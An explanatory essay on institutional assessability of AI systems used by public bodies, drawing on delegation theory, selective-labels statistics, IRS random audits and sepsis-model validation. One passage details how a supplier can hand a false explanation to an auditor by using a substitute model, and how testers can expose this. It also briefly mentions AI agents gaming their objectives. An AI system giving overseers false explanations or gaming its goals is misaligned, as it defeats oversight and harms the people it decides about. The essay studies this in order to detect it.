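# When institutions can assess the AI systems they depend on

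## What does it mean for an institution to be able to assess an AI system?

Government agencies, courts, election offices and hospitals now act on the outputs of AI systems that other organisations built. Institutional assessability is the ability of such a body to judge, on good grounds, whether a system works well enough to keep. Researchers studying it draw mostly on political science and an economic theory of delegation. It matters for democratic government because an agency that cannot judge its tools cannot answer for them to the legislature or to the people whose cases it decides.

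Suppose a benefits agency buys a fraud-risk score from a software company. The company's model scores each new claim from 0 to 100. Investigators open the files with the highest scores, and the agency stops payment while they look. After two years the contract comes up for renewal, and the director has to decide whether to keep the score. The company describes the model as highly accurate, and the investigators do find fraud in some of the files they open. But nobody knows how much fraud was in the files they didn't open, or how many honest claimants went a month without money.

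### Delegating a task to software

The director faces what economists call a principal-agent problem. A principal gives a task to an agent who knows things the principal does not, may have different goals, and is expensive to monitor. *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Agency Costs, and Institution-Based Trust* (Dowding and Taylor, 2024) uses the example of a car owner and a mechanic. The owner wants a cheap and sound repair, the mechanic wants to earn money, and the owner cannot see under the bonnet.

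In 1976, Jensen and Meckling called the losses from such arrangements agency costs. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies their three components to AI. Monitoring costs are what the principal spends on checking the agent. For the benefits agency, these would be the staff hours spent re-examining a sample of claims. Bonding costs are what the agent spends on assuring the principal of good conduct, which here would be the company's spending on certificates and guarantees. The residual loss is the value still lost, despite the checking and assurance, because the agent decides differently from how the principal would have. Here it would be the fraud missed and the honest claimants stopped.

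Monitoring has a limit. Dowding and Taylor point out that if the car owner could check everything the mechanic did, the owner might as well do the repair. The same holds when an agency buys software, because it wants the software to use information that officials lack the time or ability to use. A sensible principal therefore wants enough evidence for a sound judgement and accepts that the evidence will be partial.

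The political scientist Gary Miller set out six assumptions of the standard principal-agent model in 2005. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) concluded that all six apply when the agent is an AI system used in public administration, though their own discussion suggests a more mixed verdict.

Two of the six conditions apply easily to AI systems. One is that the agent's actions affect the principal's results, as they do when a score stops payments. The other is that the principal cannot observe those actions directly and must infer performance from outcomes, as is largely the case with most machine-learning systems.

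The assumption that agents are self-interested and will shirk does not apply to software, which has no interests. Wuttke and colleagues replace it with a technical kind of divergence, caused by biased training data, errors in the model's specification or badly defined objectives. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* traces part of the problem to objectives, which nobody can write down completely. An agent told to resolve support tickets quickly may close them unresolved. A fraud model trained on past investigations may learn which claimants investigators used to suspect. An AI agent may also use sources that the principal never sees and would have rejected.

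This changes what the principal can do. Much of the classical theory concerns incentives, such as pay that depends on results or the threat of dismissal, which can influence the company that sells a model but not the model itself. Dowding and Taylor observe that an algorithm cannot take advantage of a user's ignorance, but the firm behind it can, as when an online shop steers customers towards goods with a higher markup. They assume that systems cannot form preferences of their own or hide them on purpose. That assumption is safer for a fraud score than for agentic systems, which pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision.

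Miller's list also requires a single principal able to set the terms of the delegation, a role Wuttke and colleagues give to policymakers and senior administrators. The American Interest's *Principled Agents* (2013) disputes that government ever has a single principal: a police department answers to a mayor who wants crime figures down and to minority groups who want an end to racial profiling. The benefits agency likewise answers to a finance ministry that wants smaller losses to fraud and to claimants' organisations that want fewer wrongful stops. A score that satisfies one may not satisfy the other, so "well enough" has no fixed meaning until someone with the authority to define it does so.

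The remaining assumptions are that both sides know the rules of the game and act rationally within them, and that the principal can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Software does optimise in a sense, but managers who know its goal may still be unable to predict how it will behave in unfamiliar cases. On bargaining power, Wuttke and colleagues concede that governments often buy standard products on a vendor's terms, and that delegation is harder to revoke once the officials who used to do the work have left. The information problem is therefore almost the same with software, but the usual remedies are weaker, so more depends on checking results.

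Some writers prefer not to describe AI systems as agents. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) treats an AI system as part of the structure of a bureaucracy in Max Weber's sense, within which an organisation can distribute responsibility deliberately. Digital systems do not necessarily keep the records that accountability requires, and officials who believe that AI is unaccountable by nature may buy systems that are in fact unaccountable. This is a good reason not to blame the model, but it does not answer the director's question, because a part of the structure can also work badly, and somebody has to be able to find out.

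### From citizens to the model

The agency is itself an agent, because ministers delegate work to it. *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies*, a comparison of 17 West European countries, divides government into four acts of delegation: from voters to their representatives, from parliament to the prime minister and cabinet, within the cabinet, and from ministers to civil servants. An agency that buys a fraud score adds two more, from itself to the supplier and from the supplier to the model. Delegation also happens inside the agency. *New development* (2026), an article on governments' use of AI agents, distinguishes three relationships: an official relying on an AI agent, a senior official relying on a junior who can use one, and a government relying on a private developer. In each of these relationships, the two sides can come to have different goals and information.

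People at different points in this chain need to know different things. A caseworker needs to know how much weight to give a score of 87. The director needs to know whether the score finds more fraud than the old mixture of tip-offs and random checks, and how much it harms honest claimants, neither of which a single file can show. The supplier needs to know whether a model that did well on its test data also does well on this agency's claimants. The legislature, which granted the money and the powers, needs a believable account of whether the agency uses them as the statute intended, but it doesn't need the error rate for each region. Most citizens need to know that someone competent and impartial has checked the system, though a claimant whose payment has stopped also needs a reason and a way to object.

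The sources of opacity also differ along the chain. Dowding and Taylor borrow from Burrell a distinction between three of them: a company's deliberate secrecy, the user's lack of technical training, and the scale and strangeness of the computation. The first two make it hard for the agency to assess its supplier, though a contract clause or a new member of staff can help. The third makes the model hard for everyone to understand, including the supplier's engineers. When a bad result occurs, the agency may be unable to tell whether the company acted in its own interests or out of ignorance.

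Knowledge moves up the chain only if someone further down has produced it. If the agency never compared its scores with what turned out to be true, the minister has no findings to report, and the legislature has none to examine unless it sends its own auditors.

Institutions can control bodies that have more expertise than they do, and governments have long done so. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) starts from the general problem that agencies know more about their fields than the legislatures that create them or the courts that review them, and may stray from their original purposes. Administrative law addresses this with rules on when a legislature may delegate, what it may delegate, and which procedures the agency must follow. Judges can review a decision on drug safety without training in pharmacology, but they depend on the agency to have assembled evidence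 and reasons. An agency that merely passes on a supplier's number may have neither.

### How the word came into use

The term "assessable" was used in science policy before it was applied to AI in government. The Royal Society's *Science as an open enterprise* (2012) considers what scientists should do with their data when datasets are enormous. It cites the philosopher Onora O'Neill, a member of its working group, in arguing that disclosure alone has very little value. Under its four requirements for useful openness, data must be accessible, so that people can find them; intelligible to those who want to scrutinise them; assessable; and usable by others, which requires background information on how the researchers collected and treated them.

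By assessable the group meant that recipients can judge whether claims are speculation or rest on evidence, whether the source is competent, and who paid for the work and whether that might have influenced it. The group admitted that usually only an expert can judge competence, and that everyone else, including scientists from other fields, has to rely on peer review. So even in 2012 the standard allowed for assessment by proxy. The standard also depended on the audience. The group's simplest case was the regulator of clinical trials, which has well-defined rules for the data that must come with an application and grants no licence without that data. A patients' group might be interested in the same data, but it is harder to work out what researchers can responsibly release to them.

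The science ministers of the G8 countries adopted the list in 2013 and added "discoverable" to the top, as the Royal Society (2014) noted in a consultation response. *The birth of modern science* applies the standard to the computer code behind a published paper as well as to the data. Collins (2012), a member of the working group, wrote in *An intelligently open enterprise* that large-scale disclosure cannot usually meet the criteria, and estimated that preparing data properly costs between 1 and 10 per cent of research funding.

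Wuttke and colleagues came to the word by way of delegation theory. They separate three tensions that arise when a government hands work to AI. Assessability concerns whether the principal can evaluate how the system decides. Dependency concerns whether the government can still take the work back, after it has let its own expertise run down and arranged its routines around the system. Contestability concerns whether anyone can challenge a decision and get it changed. (They also ran a survey experiment on how British respondents react to each.)

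The separation is useful because the three can vary independently. Suppose the benefits agency establishes that its score performs no better than chance, but it let its experienced investigators go a year ago. It can assess the system but still depends on it. Or suppose that claimants win their appeals easily, but nobody adds up the results. Each decision is contestable, but the agency doesn't know how often the score is wrong. It would learn something by adding up the appeals, though only about people with the time and confidence to appeal.

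Sandri and Novelli (2026) go further in *How to Detect and Measure the AI Dangers to Democracy*, making institutional assessability the central condition for democratic control over AI. They apply principal-agent theory to administration, elections and the flow of public information, and propose indicators for each. Their earlier conference paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy*, treats AI systems and their providers together as the agents. This fits the benefits agency, which can observe neither the model's reasoning nor what the company knows.

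There is a decent argument that assessability is central to an institution's control over an AI system. An agency that doesn't know whether its scoring system works has no grounds for cancelling the contract, demanding changes or defending the scores against unfair criticism. Appeals and exit clauses are of limited use to people who cannot tell when to use them. But assessability is not enough on its own, because an agency that knows its system is bad and cannot stop using it has very little control.

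### A working definition

Assessability, in the sense that fits the director's problem, is an institution's practical ability to reach a justified judgement on whether an AI system it relies on does its task well enough. This is wider than the 2025 definition, which depends on understanding how decisions are made. Such understanding may help, but it is not enough. The agency could know every weight and threshold in its scoring formula and still not know whether the people it flags commit fraud more often than the people it doesn't flag. With a good enough check on the results, it could find that out without seeing the formula.

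Dowding and Taylor reach much the same view, concluding that what matters for trust is "evaluability rather than transparency". But they consider only harms to the person who chose the algorithm, and much of their remedy consists of competition, certification and reviews that help users choose well. A benefits claimant does not choose the system that produces their score. If the score stops the wrong payments, the agency may notice little and be quite satisfied, so it has to count harms to other people when it judges the system.

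The definition refers to the task rather than the single decision to account for some newer systems. When a tool produces scores, an official can in principle look at each one before acting on it. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) argues that findings about such tools do not transfer to agentic systems, which act across several other systems with no human review at each step, so oversight has to happen at a different point. The review behind the typology found no studies of agentic systems among the papers it covered. For now, claims about how well public bodies can oversee these systems rest more on reasoning than on observation.

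Whether the director can reach a justified judgement depends on five conditions. The agency needs outcome evidence, which here means reliable knowledge of whether claims were fraudulent, including some that the score rated low. It needs access, which means at least being able to run test cases through the same version of the model that scores real claimants. It needs capacity, meaning people who can design such a test and interpret its results, with the time and money to do it. It needs independence, meaning that those people lose nothing by reporting failure. A supplier hoping for renewal does not qualify, and perhaps neither does the manager who championed the purchase. Finally, it needs authority, meaning a legal right to demand the evidence and the power to change the system or switch it off if the results are bad.

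## How does assessability differ from technical transparency?

None of these five conditions requires the director to see inside the model. Technical transparency is the availability of information about how a system works and how its makers built it, such as code, training data, explanations of single decisions, or weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Assessability instead concerns what an institution can judge. An agency can have either without the other, although writers often merge the two, as Wuttke and colleagues do.

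| | The agency can judge how well the score works | The agency cannot judge it |
|---|---|---|
| The agency can see inside | A published points formula. Investigators also examine a random sample of claims, and the agency compares their findings with the points. | A neural network with published code and weights. The agency has no reliable record of which past claims were fraudulent. |
| The agency cannot see inside | A sealed model on the supplier's servers. The agency compares its scores with investigators' findings on a random sample of claims. | A sealed model and a brochure that calls it highly accurate. Investigators open only the files with high scores. |

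Suppose the director of the benefits agency starts with the sealed model and the brochure, and the supplier then publishes everything. The agency's engineers can now run the model on their own computers, reproduce any score and find which inputs affect it most. But they cannot learn from the supplier's files which claimants committed fraud.

Suppose that the supplier publishes nothing, but investigators examine a random sample of 1,000 claims without knowing the scores. They find fraud in 30. The agency then looks up the scores and sees that 24 of the 30 had scores among the 100 highest. A random ranking would have put about three in that group. The director knows that the score finds fraud far better than chance, and also that 76 of the 100 claimants with the highest scores were honest. This is enough to start debating whether to renew the contract. The director still doesn't know why the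 model works, how to repair it, or whether it will keep working when the claims change.

Election security has a similar idea called software independence. A voting system is software-independent if an undetected error in its software cannot cause an undetectable change in the result.

### Why seeing is not knowing

Opacity makes a system hard to understand, but it doesn't by itself make the results hard to measure. Burrell identified three sources of opacity in 2016: the company's secrecy, the user's lack of training, and the scale of the computation. Publication removes only the secrecy. The random sample avoids all three because it uses only scores and findings.

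People who put their hope in transparency assume that observing a system gives insight into it, and that this insight gives them the knowledge needed to govern it. Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, list ten ways this reasoning can fail. Several concern what people can know about a system. When Google's photo app labelled Black people as gorillas, users found the problem by looking at the labels, but the engineers could not say exactly where the fault lay, even with complete access to the system. Time is another difficulty, because even the full code, training data and test data give only a snapshot of a system that its owners keep updating or that keeps learning. Some information also never exists in a form that anyone could disclose. A program might compute a variable that corresponds to race, use it and discard it, leaving no record that someone could obtain through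 a freedom of information request.

An organisation can also obey a disclosure rule by handing over so many documents that nobody finds the page that matters. Disclosure leaves individuals to find, interpret and act on the information, and it may change nothing if the organisation doesn't mind the exposure. Ananny and Crawford conclude that people should look across a system, at how code, staff and rules work together, rather than only inside it.

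Their article is conceptual and does not measure how often disclosure fails. Some of its objections also apply to testing. A sample of last year's claims is also a snapshot, and an agency may ignore a bad test result as easily as it ignores a published file. The article still supports the narrower claim that access to the inside of a system doesn't amount to a judgement on it. Experience with public records also supports this claim. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem*, open-government rules fall short of their aims when governments use algorithms, and this is partly why transparency campaigns have moved away from source code and data.

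*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) gives the best-known legal version of the argument. It argues that disclosing source code is often neither sufficient nor necessary to show that a process is fair. Disclosure is often insufficient because code is hard to analyse, especially in machine learning, where much of the code specifies how to train the model and the behaviour depends on the resulting weights. It is often unnecessary because computer science offers other techniques, including cryptographic proofs that a system followed a fixed rule. The word "often" leaves room for cases in which someone does have to read the code.

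Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replied that these technical tools have a similar weakness. Bias often comes from wider social processes, so a constraint built into the program cannot guarantee a fair result. If past investigators mostly suspected migrants, a proof that the fraud model applied its rule consistently may only show that it repeated their suspicion. Kim therefore defends audits that compare a system's effects on different groups. Kroll and colleagues had been sceptical of such audits, partly because they thought a US Supreme Court ruling, *Ricci v. DeStefano*, might stop an organisation from correcting the bias it found. That objection concerns legal authority, since an agency with good evidence of bias may still need a lawyer's advice on what it may change.

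### Why one explanation proves little

When a supplier sends a reason with each score, the agency can check the reason and pass it on to the claimant without having to read code. But *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) proved that nobody can tell from a single explanation whether a remote service has given its true reason. The paper compares such a service to a bouncer who turns people away for the colour of their skin and tells them it was something else.

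Suppose the fraud model uses nationality, which the law forbids, and the supplier wants to hide this. A claimant's payment stops. The supplier can produce a false explanation in four steps:

1. The real model, *C*, takes all the claimant's data, permitted and forbidden, and returns the decision "stop".
2. The supplier builds a substitute model, *C′*, which uses only the permitted data and also returns "stop" for this claimant.
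3. The supplier generates an accurate explanation of *C′*, for example that the claimant's declared working hours changed three times in a year.
4. The claimant receives the decision of *C* with the explanation of *C′*.

She can confirm that her hours changed three times and that the explanation fits the decision. The explanation also implies that the model stops everyone whose hours changed three times, but she cannot check that from her own case. Studying the message more closely won't help, because a supplier with a lawful model could have sent her the same one.

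The substitute is easy to find because it has to agree with the real model on only one case. Every possible model that uses only permitted data can be paired with its opposite, which reverses all its decisions. Exactly one model in each pair returns "stop" for this claimant, so half of all the possible models will work. Some of them would give odd explanations ("because it is you"), so Le Merrer and Trédan also give a practical method for decision trees, which reach a decision through a series of yes-or-no questions. The supplier deletes each question about forbidden data and reconnects the tree along the branch the claimant followed.

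A tester can detect the lie by comparing cases. Two claimants with identical permitted data but different nationalities should receive the same decision. If they don't, they form what Le Merrer and Trédan call an incoherent pair. A model that ignores the forbidden data never produces such a pair, while a model that relies on them produces at least one among its possible inputs. Finding a pair therefore proves that the model uses forbidden data, but a tester who finds none can rule this out only by trying every possible input.

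To see how hard the search is, they trained 30 small neural networks on a standard set of 1,000 German bank customers, each described by 24 features. They took 50 customers and gave each of them, in turn, the sensitive features of the other 49. When they swapped employment, sex and marital status, age, and foreigner status all together, the decision changed in 4.25 per cent of cases. When they swapped only sex and marital status, it changed in 0.27 per cent. They estimated that a tester who wanted 99 per cent confidence would need 160 pairs to check all four together and 2,555 to check sex and marital status alone. (The average rates by themselves imply rather fewer, about 110 and 1,700.)

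Le Merrer and Trédan present these numbers as evidence that detection is hard. It is hard for a claimant, who can hardly file 160 invented claims, and a supplier can block anyone who sends too many queries. But for an agency with the right to run test cases, checking 2,555 pairs is a small job for a computer. The proof therefore supports not relying on explanations alone much more strongly than it supports the conclusion that an institution can't find out the truth.

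The experiment may still overstate what a tester can detect. Its models were small and had few inputs, whereas researchers have counted up to 893 features in Facebook's placement of advertisements. The test also catches only the direct use of a feature on the list. A model that infers nationality from a postcode will pass because it treats both claimants in a pair alike.

### Auditability, explainability and answerability

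Recent definitions of neighbouring concepts help show what is distinctive about assessability. In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) distinguish three terms that people often confuse. Transparency is the availability of information about a system's design, data, decision-making and use. Explainability means making the system's workings understandable to people. A system is auditable if it and the processes around it can be systematically and independently evaluated against standards set in advance. Auditability depends on things like documentation, traceable data and access to logs. Transparency and explainability help, but a system can be auditable without them. The paper also incorporates "reviewability", an earlier idea from Cobbe and colleagues that stresses records of how an organisation built and used a system.

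Auditability is similar to assessability but differs in two ways. First, it is a property of the system and the processes around it, while assessability is a property of the institution. Even if the fraud score had perfect logs and documents, an agency with nobody able to read them still couldn't assess it. Second, an audit compares a system with an existing standard. If the standard requires a risk register and a named data officer, the supplier can pass without anyone learning how many honest claimants lost a month's money.

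Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparency as Answerability*, redefine transparency as a relation between a system and a role, such as job candidate, recruiter or appeals assessor. Each role's rights and duties give rise to legitimate questions. A system is transparent to a role to the degree that people in that role can get those questions answered from the information the system holds and the access they have. The paper represents the whole decision process, human and technical, as a network of places where information sits and channels that transform it. It distinguishes knowing how this network is laid out, which it compares to having a manual in a drawer, from being able to read what happened in a particular case, which it compares to having a wall of live gauges. People in a given role often need both.

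The researchers tried the model on a municipality that was considering a commercial recruitment tool. The tool interviews candidates by chat, scores their answers and gives recruiters a ranked list. Using more than ten hours of interviews with the supplier and the municipality's staff, and documents from both, the researchers judged whether people in five roles could answer 24 questions under the existing human process and under three ways of introducing the tool.

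The software was the same in all three cases, but recruiters' ability to tell whether a candidate met the criteria depended on which tasks it took over. A certificate for the software alone would not have shown this difference. If the tool only took in applications and filtered out people who lacked a mandatory qualification, recruiters could still tell, because they scored every remaining candidate themselves. If its scores replaced theirs, they could tell only in part. If it also cut off everyone below a certain rank, they could not tell at all for the people it had excluded, because no human had looked at them.

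Two faults accounted for many of the gaps. First, the supplier sent a minority of candidates to outside human scorers, and the output did not show which ones. The software scored each answer separately, while the human scorers took earlier answers into account, so the same total could mean different things. An appeals assessor who saw good answers with low marks could not tell whether the software or a person had scored them. Second, the municipality's recruiters and managers chose candidates in meetings that left no record beyond rough scores and personal notes. As a result, an appeals assessor could not establish whether the old, fully human process had followed its own procedure. This became partly possible once the tool's scores replaced the recruiters'. After the assessment, the municipality began to log informal decisions and required the supplier to disclose which candidates humans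 had scored.

These are the researchers' own verdicts on a tool that nobody had yet used there. Brännström also co-owns the auditing firm that carried out the paid assessment. Even so, the case shows that transparency problems can lie in an organisation's habits as much as in a model, and that fairly ordinary changes can fix them.

The list of questions also shows how answerability differs from assessability. The roles' 24 questions cover criteria, reasons, consistency and procedure, but not whether the candidates the tool ranks highly turn out to be better at the job. The municipality could answer all of them and still not know whether the tool works. Brännström and colleagues leave the choice of questions to others, so someone could add one about job performance, but answering it would require data on the later performance of the people hired and of some whom the tool had ranked low.

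### The case for disclosure

An institution with good outcome data still needs transparency. The sealed fraud score, for example, put 24 of 30 frauds among its top 100 claims, but it also put 76 honest people there. If one of them has lost her payment, the score's success rate doesn't tell her what the agency held against her, which she needs to know to show that it is wrong.

European law supports her to some extent. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act and the EU's data protection regulation both contain rights to a meaningful explanation. Brännström and colleagues adopt the legal scholar Margot Kaminski's point that a person's other rights determine what that person must be able to see. Someone with a right to correct errors has to see the errors, and someone with a right not to suffer discrimination has to see which factors counted, neither of which an average over thousands of claimants can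 show.

In the director's agency, payment stops while investigators examine a file, so the claimant is owed a reason for being selected as well as the investigator's reasons for the decision. If selection did no harm, the agency could argue that the investigator's reasons are enough and that nobody needs to explain the model, since the score is only used to select files and the decision rests on what the investigator finds. A right to reasons adds to the work of assessment, because a supplier's explanation may be false and the agency has to test it against the model's behaviour before passing it on.

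Disclosure also makes assessment easier. From outside, Le Merrer and Trédan needed an estimated 2,555 pairs to check whether a model used sex and marital status. Someone with the list of inputs can see in a minute whether those fields are on it, then use testing to measure how much they matter. A description of the training data helps the agency decide where to look for failures. If the supplier trained the model on employees, the agency should draw extra cases from the self-employed. In the recruitment case, a label showing who had scored each candidate would let the municipality measure the accuracy of the software and the human scorers separately, instead of getting a single figure for both.

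Little of this has to be public. Ananny and Crawford note that companies resist openness to protect trade secrets and to stop people from gaming their systems, and with a fraud score the worry about gaming is fair. But the agency's testers can receive, in confidence, the input list, the account of the training data and the record of changes. The claimant needs the information the agency used about her and a reason that someone has checked.

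## What must an institution observe to know whether the outputs are right?

The director can judge the fraud score only by comparing it with the truth about some claims, however much the supplier discloses. Evaluators call the correct answer for a case "ground truth", and someone has to establish it without relying on the system. The director also needs to know what would have happened without the score, and whether last year's findings still hold.

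Ground truth is often less reliable than its name suggests. In the benefits agency it is an investigator's finding, and an investigator may search harder if they know a claim scored 95 rather than 12. The agency can avoid this by hiding the scores from investigators. Administrative routine can also distort ground truth. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) conducts about 70 per cent of its audits by post. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports that the IRS generally disallows the item in question if the taxpayer doesn't reply in time. The records then show an error whether the taxpayer cheated or never opened the letter. A model that predicts such errors well may partly be predicting who fails to answer letters.

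### The files nobody opened

Suppose the benefits agency receives 100,000 claims in a year, of which 2,000 are fraudulent. The system flags 5,000 claims, and investigators open all of them and find 1,200 frauds.

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,200 | 3,800 | 5,000 |
| Not flagged | 800 | 94,200 | 95,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

The agency sees only the first row. The director can use it to calculate the system's precision, the share of flagged claims that are fraudulent, which is 24 per cent. The director would also like to know the system's recall, the share of all fraud that it catches. Recall is 60 per cent (1,200 of 2,000 frauds), but the agency cannot calculate it because the other 800 frauds are in files nobody opened. This is the problem of selective labels, in which an institution learns the correct answer only for the cases that it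 or its system selected for action.

A system can have high precision and still miss most of the fraud. If it flagged only the 500 most blatant claims and 400 of them were fraudulent, its precision would be 80 per cent, but it could still miss four-fifths of the fraud. The supplier's claim of high accuracy is no better guide. The system in the table classifies 95.4 per cent of claims correctly, but software that flagged no claims would classify 98 per cent correctly.

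The agency can fill in the second row by opening a random sample of unflagged claims. Suppose investigators check 1,000 of the 95,000 and find 8 frauds, a rate of 0.8 per cent. If the same rate holds for all the unflagged claims, the system missed about 760 frauds and caught 61 per cent. But another random 1,000 might have contained 5 frauds or 12, so the director needs a range:

1. The standard exact method gives a 95 per cent interval of about 0.35 to 1.57 per cent for the rate of fraud among unflagged claims. If the true rate were below 0.35 per cent, a sample would contain 8 or more frauds less than 2.5 per cent of the time. If it were above 1.57 per cent, a sample would contain 8 or fewer less than 2.5 per cent of the time.
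2. Multiplying both ends by 95,000 gives between about 330 and 1,490 missed frauds.
3. The share caught therefore lies between 1,200 ÷ (1,200 + 1,490), or 45 per cent, and 1,200 ÷ (1,200 + 330), or 78 per cent.

That is a wide range, but it would be enough to reject a supplier's claim that the system catches 90 per cent of fraud. To narrow it, the agency needs a larger sample. The usual formula for its size is

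*n* = *z*² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *E*²

where *p* is the rate the agency expects to find, *E* is the margin of error it will accept on either side, and *z* is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. With an expected rate of 0.8 per cent and a margin of 0.2 percentage points, the agency would need to check about 7,600 claims, and could then place the share caught between roughly 56 and 68 per cent. Since the margin is squared, halving it takes four times as many files. The total number of claims doesn't appear in the formula and matters only when the sample is a large part of it. A small town therefore needs nearly as many checks as a ministry to reach the same precision, and has far fewer people to do them.

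If the true error rate is *p*, the chance that a sample of *n* cases contains no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*, so after finding no errors in *n* cases, the error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. If the agency had checked 100 unflagged claims and found no fraud, the fraud rate among unflagged claims could still be 3 per cent. That would mean 2,850 missed frauds, more than twice as many as the system caught.

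Random checks put honest people under investigation, 992 of them in the sample of 1,000. The agency can reduce the harm by continuing to pay them while it checks. It can also learn more from the same number of files by sampling more heavily among claims that scored just below the threshold, as long as it corrects for this when it calculates the total. (Election officials use similar mathematics when they check vote counts against paper ballots.)

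### Random audits at the US tax agency

The IRS has judged one of its systems mainly by the first row of the table. Its Dependent Database selects most of the audited tax returns that claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to low- and middle-income workers. The system's primary performance measure was the no-change rate, the share of audits that end without a change to the tax, according to *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The no-change rate is one minus precision, and it doesn't cover returns the system did not select.

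But the IRS also audits some taxpayers at random. Its National Research Program selects about 13,500 to 15,500 returns a year and examines them almost line by line to estimate how much tax people fail to report. These random audits made up only about 2 per cent of audited returns for 2014. Elzayn and colleagues, whose team included IRS and Treasury staff, combined 71,878 random audits from 2010 to 2014 with data on about 148 million tax returns and 780,000 ordinary audits for 2014.

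Elzayn and colleagues wanted to know whether the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than others. The IRS doesn't record race, so they estimated each taxpayer's probability of being Black from first name, surname and neighbourhood. They calculated the gap in audit rates in two ways. In the first, someone with a 70 per cent probability counts as 0.7 of a Black taxpayer and 0.3 of a non-Black one. In the second, a regression line relates the probability of being Black to the chance of an audit. The first method underestimates the gap if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more than others with the same estimated probability. The second overestimates it if, among people of the same race, those with a higher estimated probability face more audits. The researchers found both patterns in about 2.5 million tax records matched to voters' self-reported race in North Carolina, so they concluded that the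 true gap lies between the two estimates.

By this method's estimates, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at between 2.9 and 4.7 times the rate of everyone else, a difference of 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points when the overall audit rate was 0.54 per cent. The Congressional Research Service's *Distribution of IRS Audits by Income and Race* uses the study's results to break down this gap. About 14 per cent of it arises because Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the EITC, 78 per cent because the IRS audits Black claimants more often than other claimants, and 8 per cent from differences among people who don't claim it.

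The IRS could measure the gap in audit rates without random audits, because it knows whom it audited, but it needed them to find out why the gap exists. Black claimants might have been audited more because they underreported more tax. Ordinary audits cannot test this explanation, since they cover only returns that the IRS already suspected. Using the random audits, Elzayn and colleagues compared claimants who underreported similar amounts and estimated that Black claimants faced more audits at every level of underreporting.

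They also simulated other ways of selecting EITC claimants. The simulated system selected Black claimants more often than others when it targeted overclaimed credits, the stated aim of the IRS's main program, and less often than others when it targeted all underreported tax. The claimants who hide the most tax tend to have business income and are disproportionately non-Black, while mistakes about which children qualify for the credit appear to be more common on Black claimants' returns. Much of the disparity therefore came from the choice of what to look for. Targeting all underreported tax would detect more unpaid tax, but each audit would cost more because business accounts take longer to check than a child's address.

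The team could not publish the confidential details of the real selection system, so its simulation results show how different aims shift the burden more reliably than they explain any one component of the software. Still, an agency with only its ordinary audits could not have done the analysis.

The findings appeared as a working paper in January 2023. That September the IRS commissioner, Werfel (2023), wrote to Congress that internal work had confirmed the general findings. He announced fewer postal audits of refundable credits, a change in how the risk scores used information about where children live, and pilots of two other selection methods. The division that handles most EITC audits started 86,521 of them in fiscal year 2024, down 53 per cent from 183,607 the year before. It also began using a new scoring model.

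It is less clear whether the selection became fairer. The Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity's *Report from the Audit Disparities and Fairness in Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024) listed missing family records and outdated models among the causes of the disparity, but the subcommittee could not tell from the available data whether the changes would work. The Treasury's inspector general for tax (TIGTA) found in *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025) that the IRS had no results yet and no measurable goals for reducing the disparity. The IRS agreed to monitor the demographics of audit selection every year. Auditing fewer EITC claimants shrinks the overall gap, because those audits cause most of it, but a smaller gap doesn't show that the new model selects the remaining claimants more fairly.

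### A supplier's claims and a hospital's patients

Selective labels are less of a problem for hospitals that use software to predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Sepsis usually shows up in a patient's medical records whether or not the software raised an alert, so the hospital can count the cases the software missed. Even so, hospitals commonly adopt these tools without checking them on their own patients, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

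Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Independent researchers later tested the model, most prominently in 2021, and found that it performed worse than it had in the company's own tests. The usual measure is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that results for the first model ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, so the same product did slightly worse than chance in one place and well in another.

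Wong and colleagues suggest several reasons for the discrepancy. One is that the model used antibiotics as an input, and a doctor who prescribes antibiotics may already suspect an infection. Another is that some labels used to judge the model did not reflect clinical criteria. The model also may not have transferred well from one hospital to another.

Epic released a second model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. Epic reported scores of 0.83 to 0.86 from three sites. Wong and colleagues tested the model on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems while the first model ran silently in the background. The old model scored between 0.65 and 0.84. The new one scored between 0.82 and 0.92, which supported Epic's claims for it on this measure.

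A hospital manager would also want to know how many of the patients the model flags have sepsis. When the researchers set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases, between 13 and 26 per cent of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital could not simply copy another's settings. The proportion also depends on whether one counts patients or individual high scores. Only 2 to 4 per cent of high scores were followed by sepsis within four hours, and staff would have had to evaluate between 24 and 69 of them to find one case.

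In calculating the 60 per cent, the researchers also followed Epic's advice to exclude patients who met the criteria for sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count available. These patients made up 9.8 to 30.1 per cent of sepsis cases, depending on the site. At the site with the largest share of these patients, counting them as missed would lower the proportion of cases caught from 60 to about 42 per cent.

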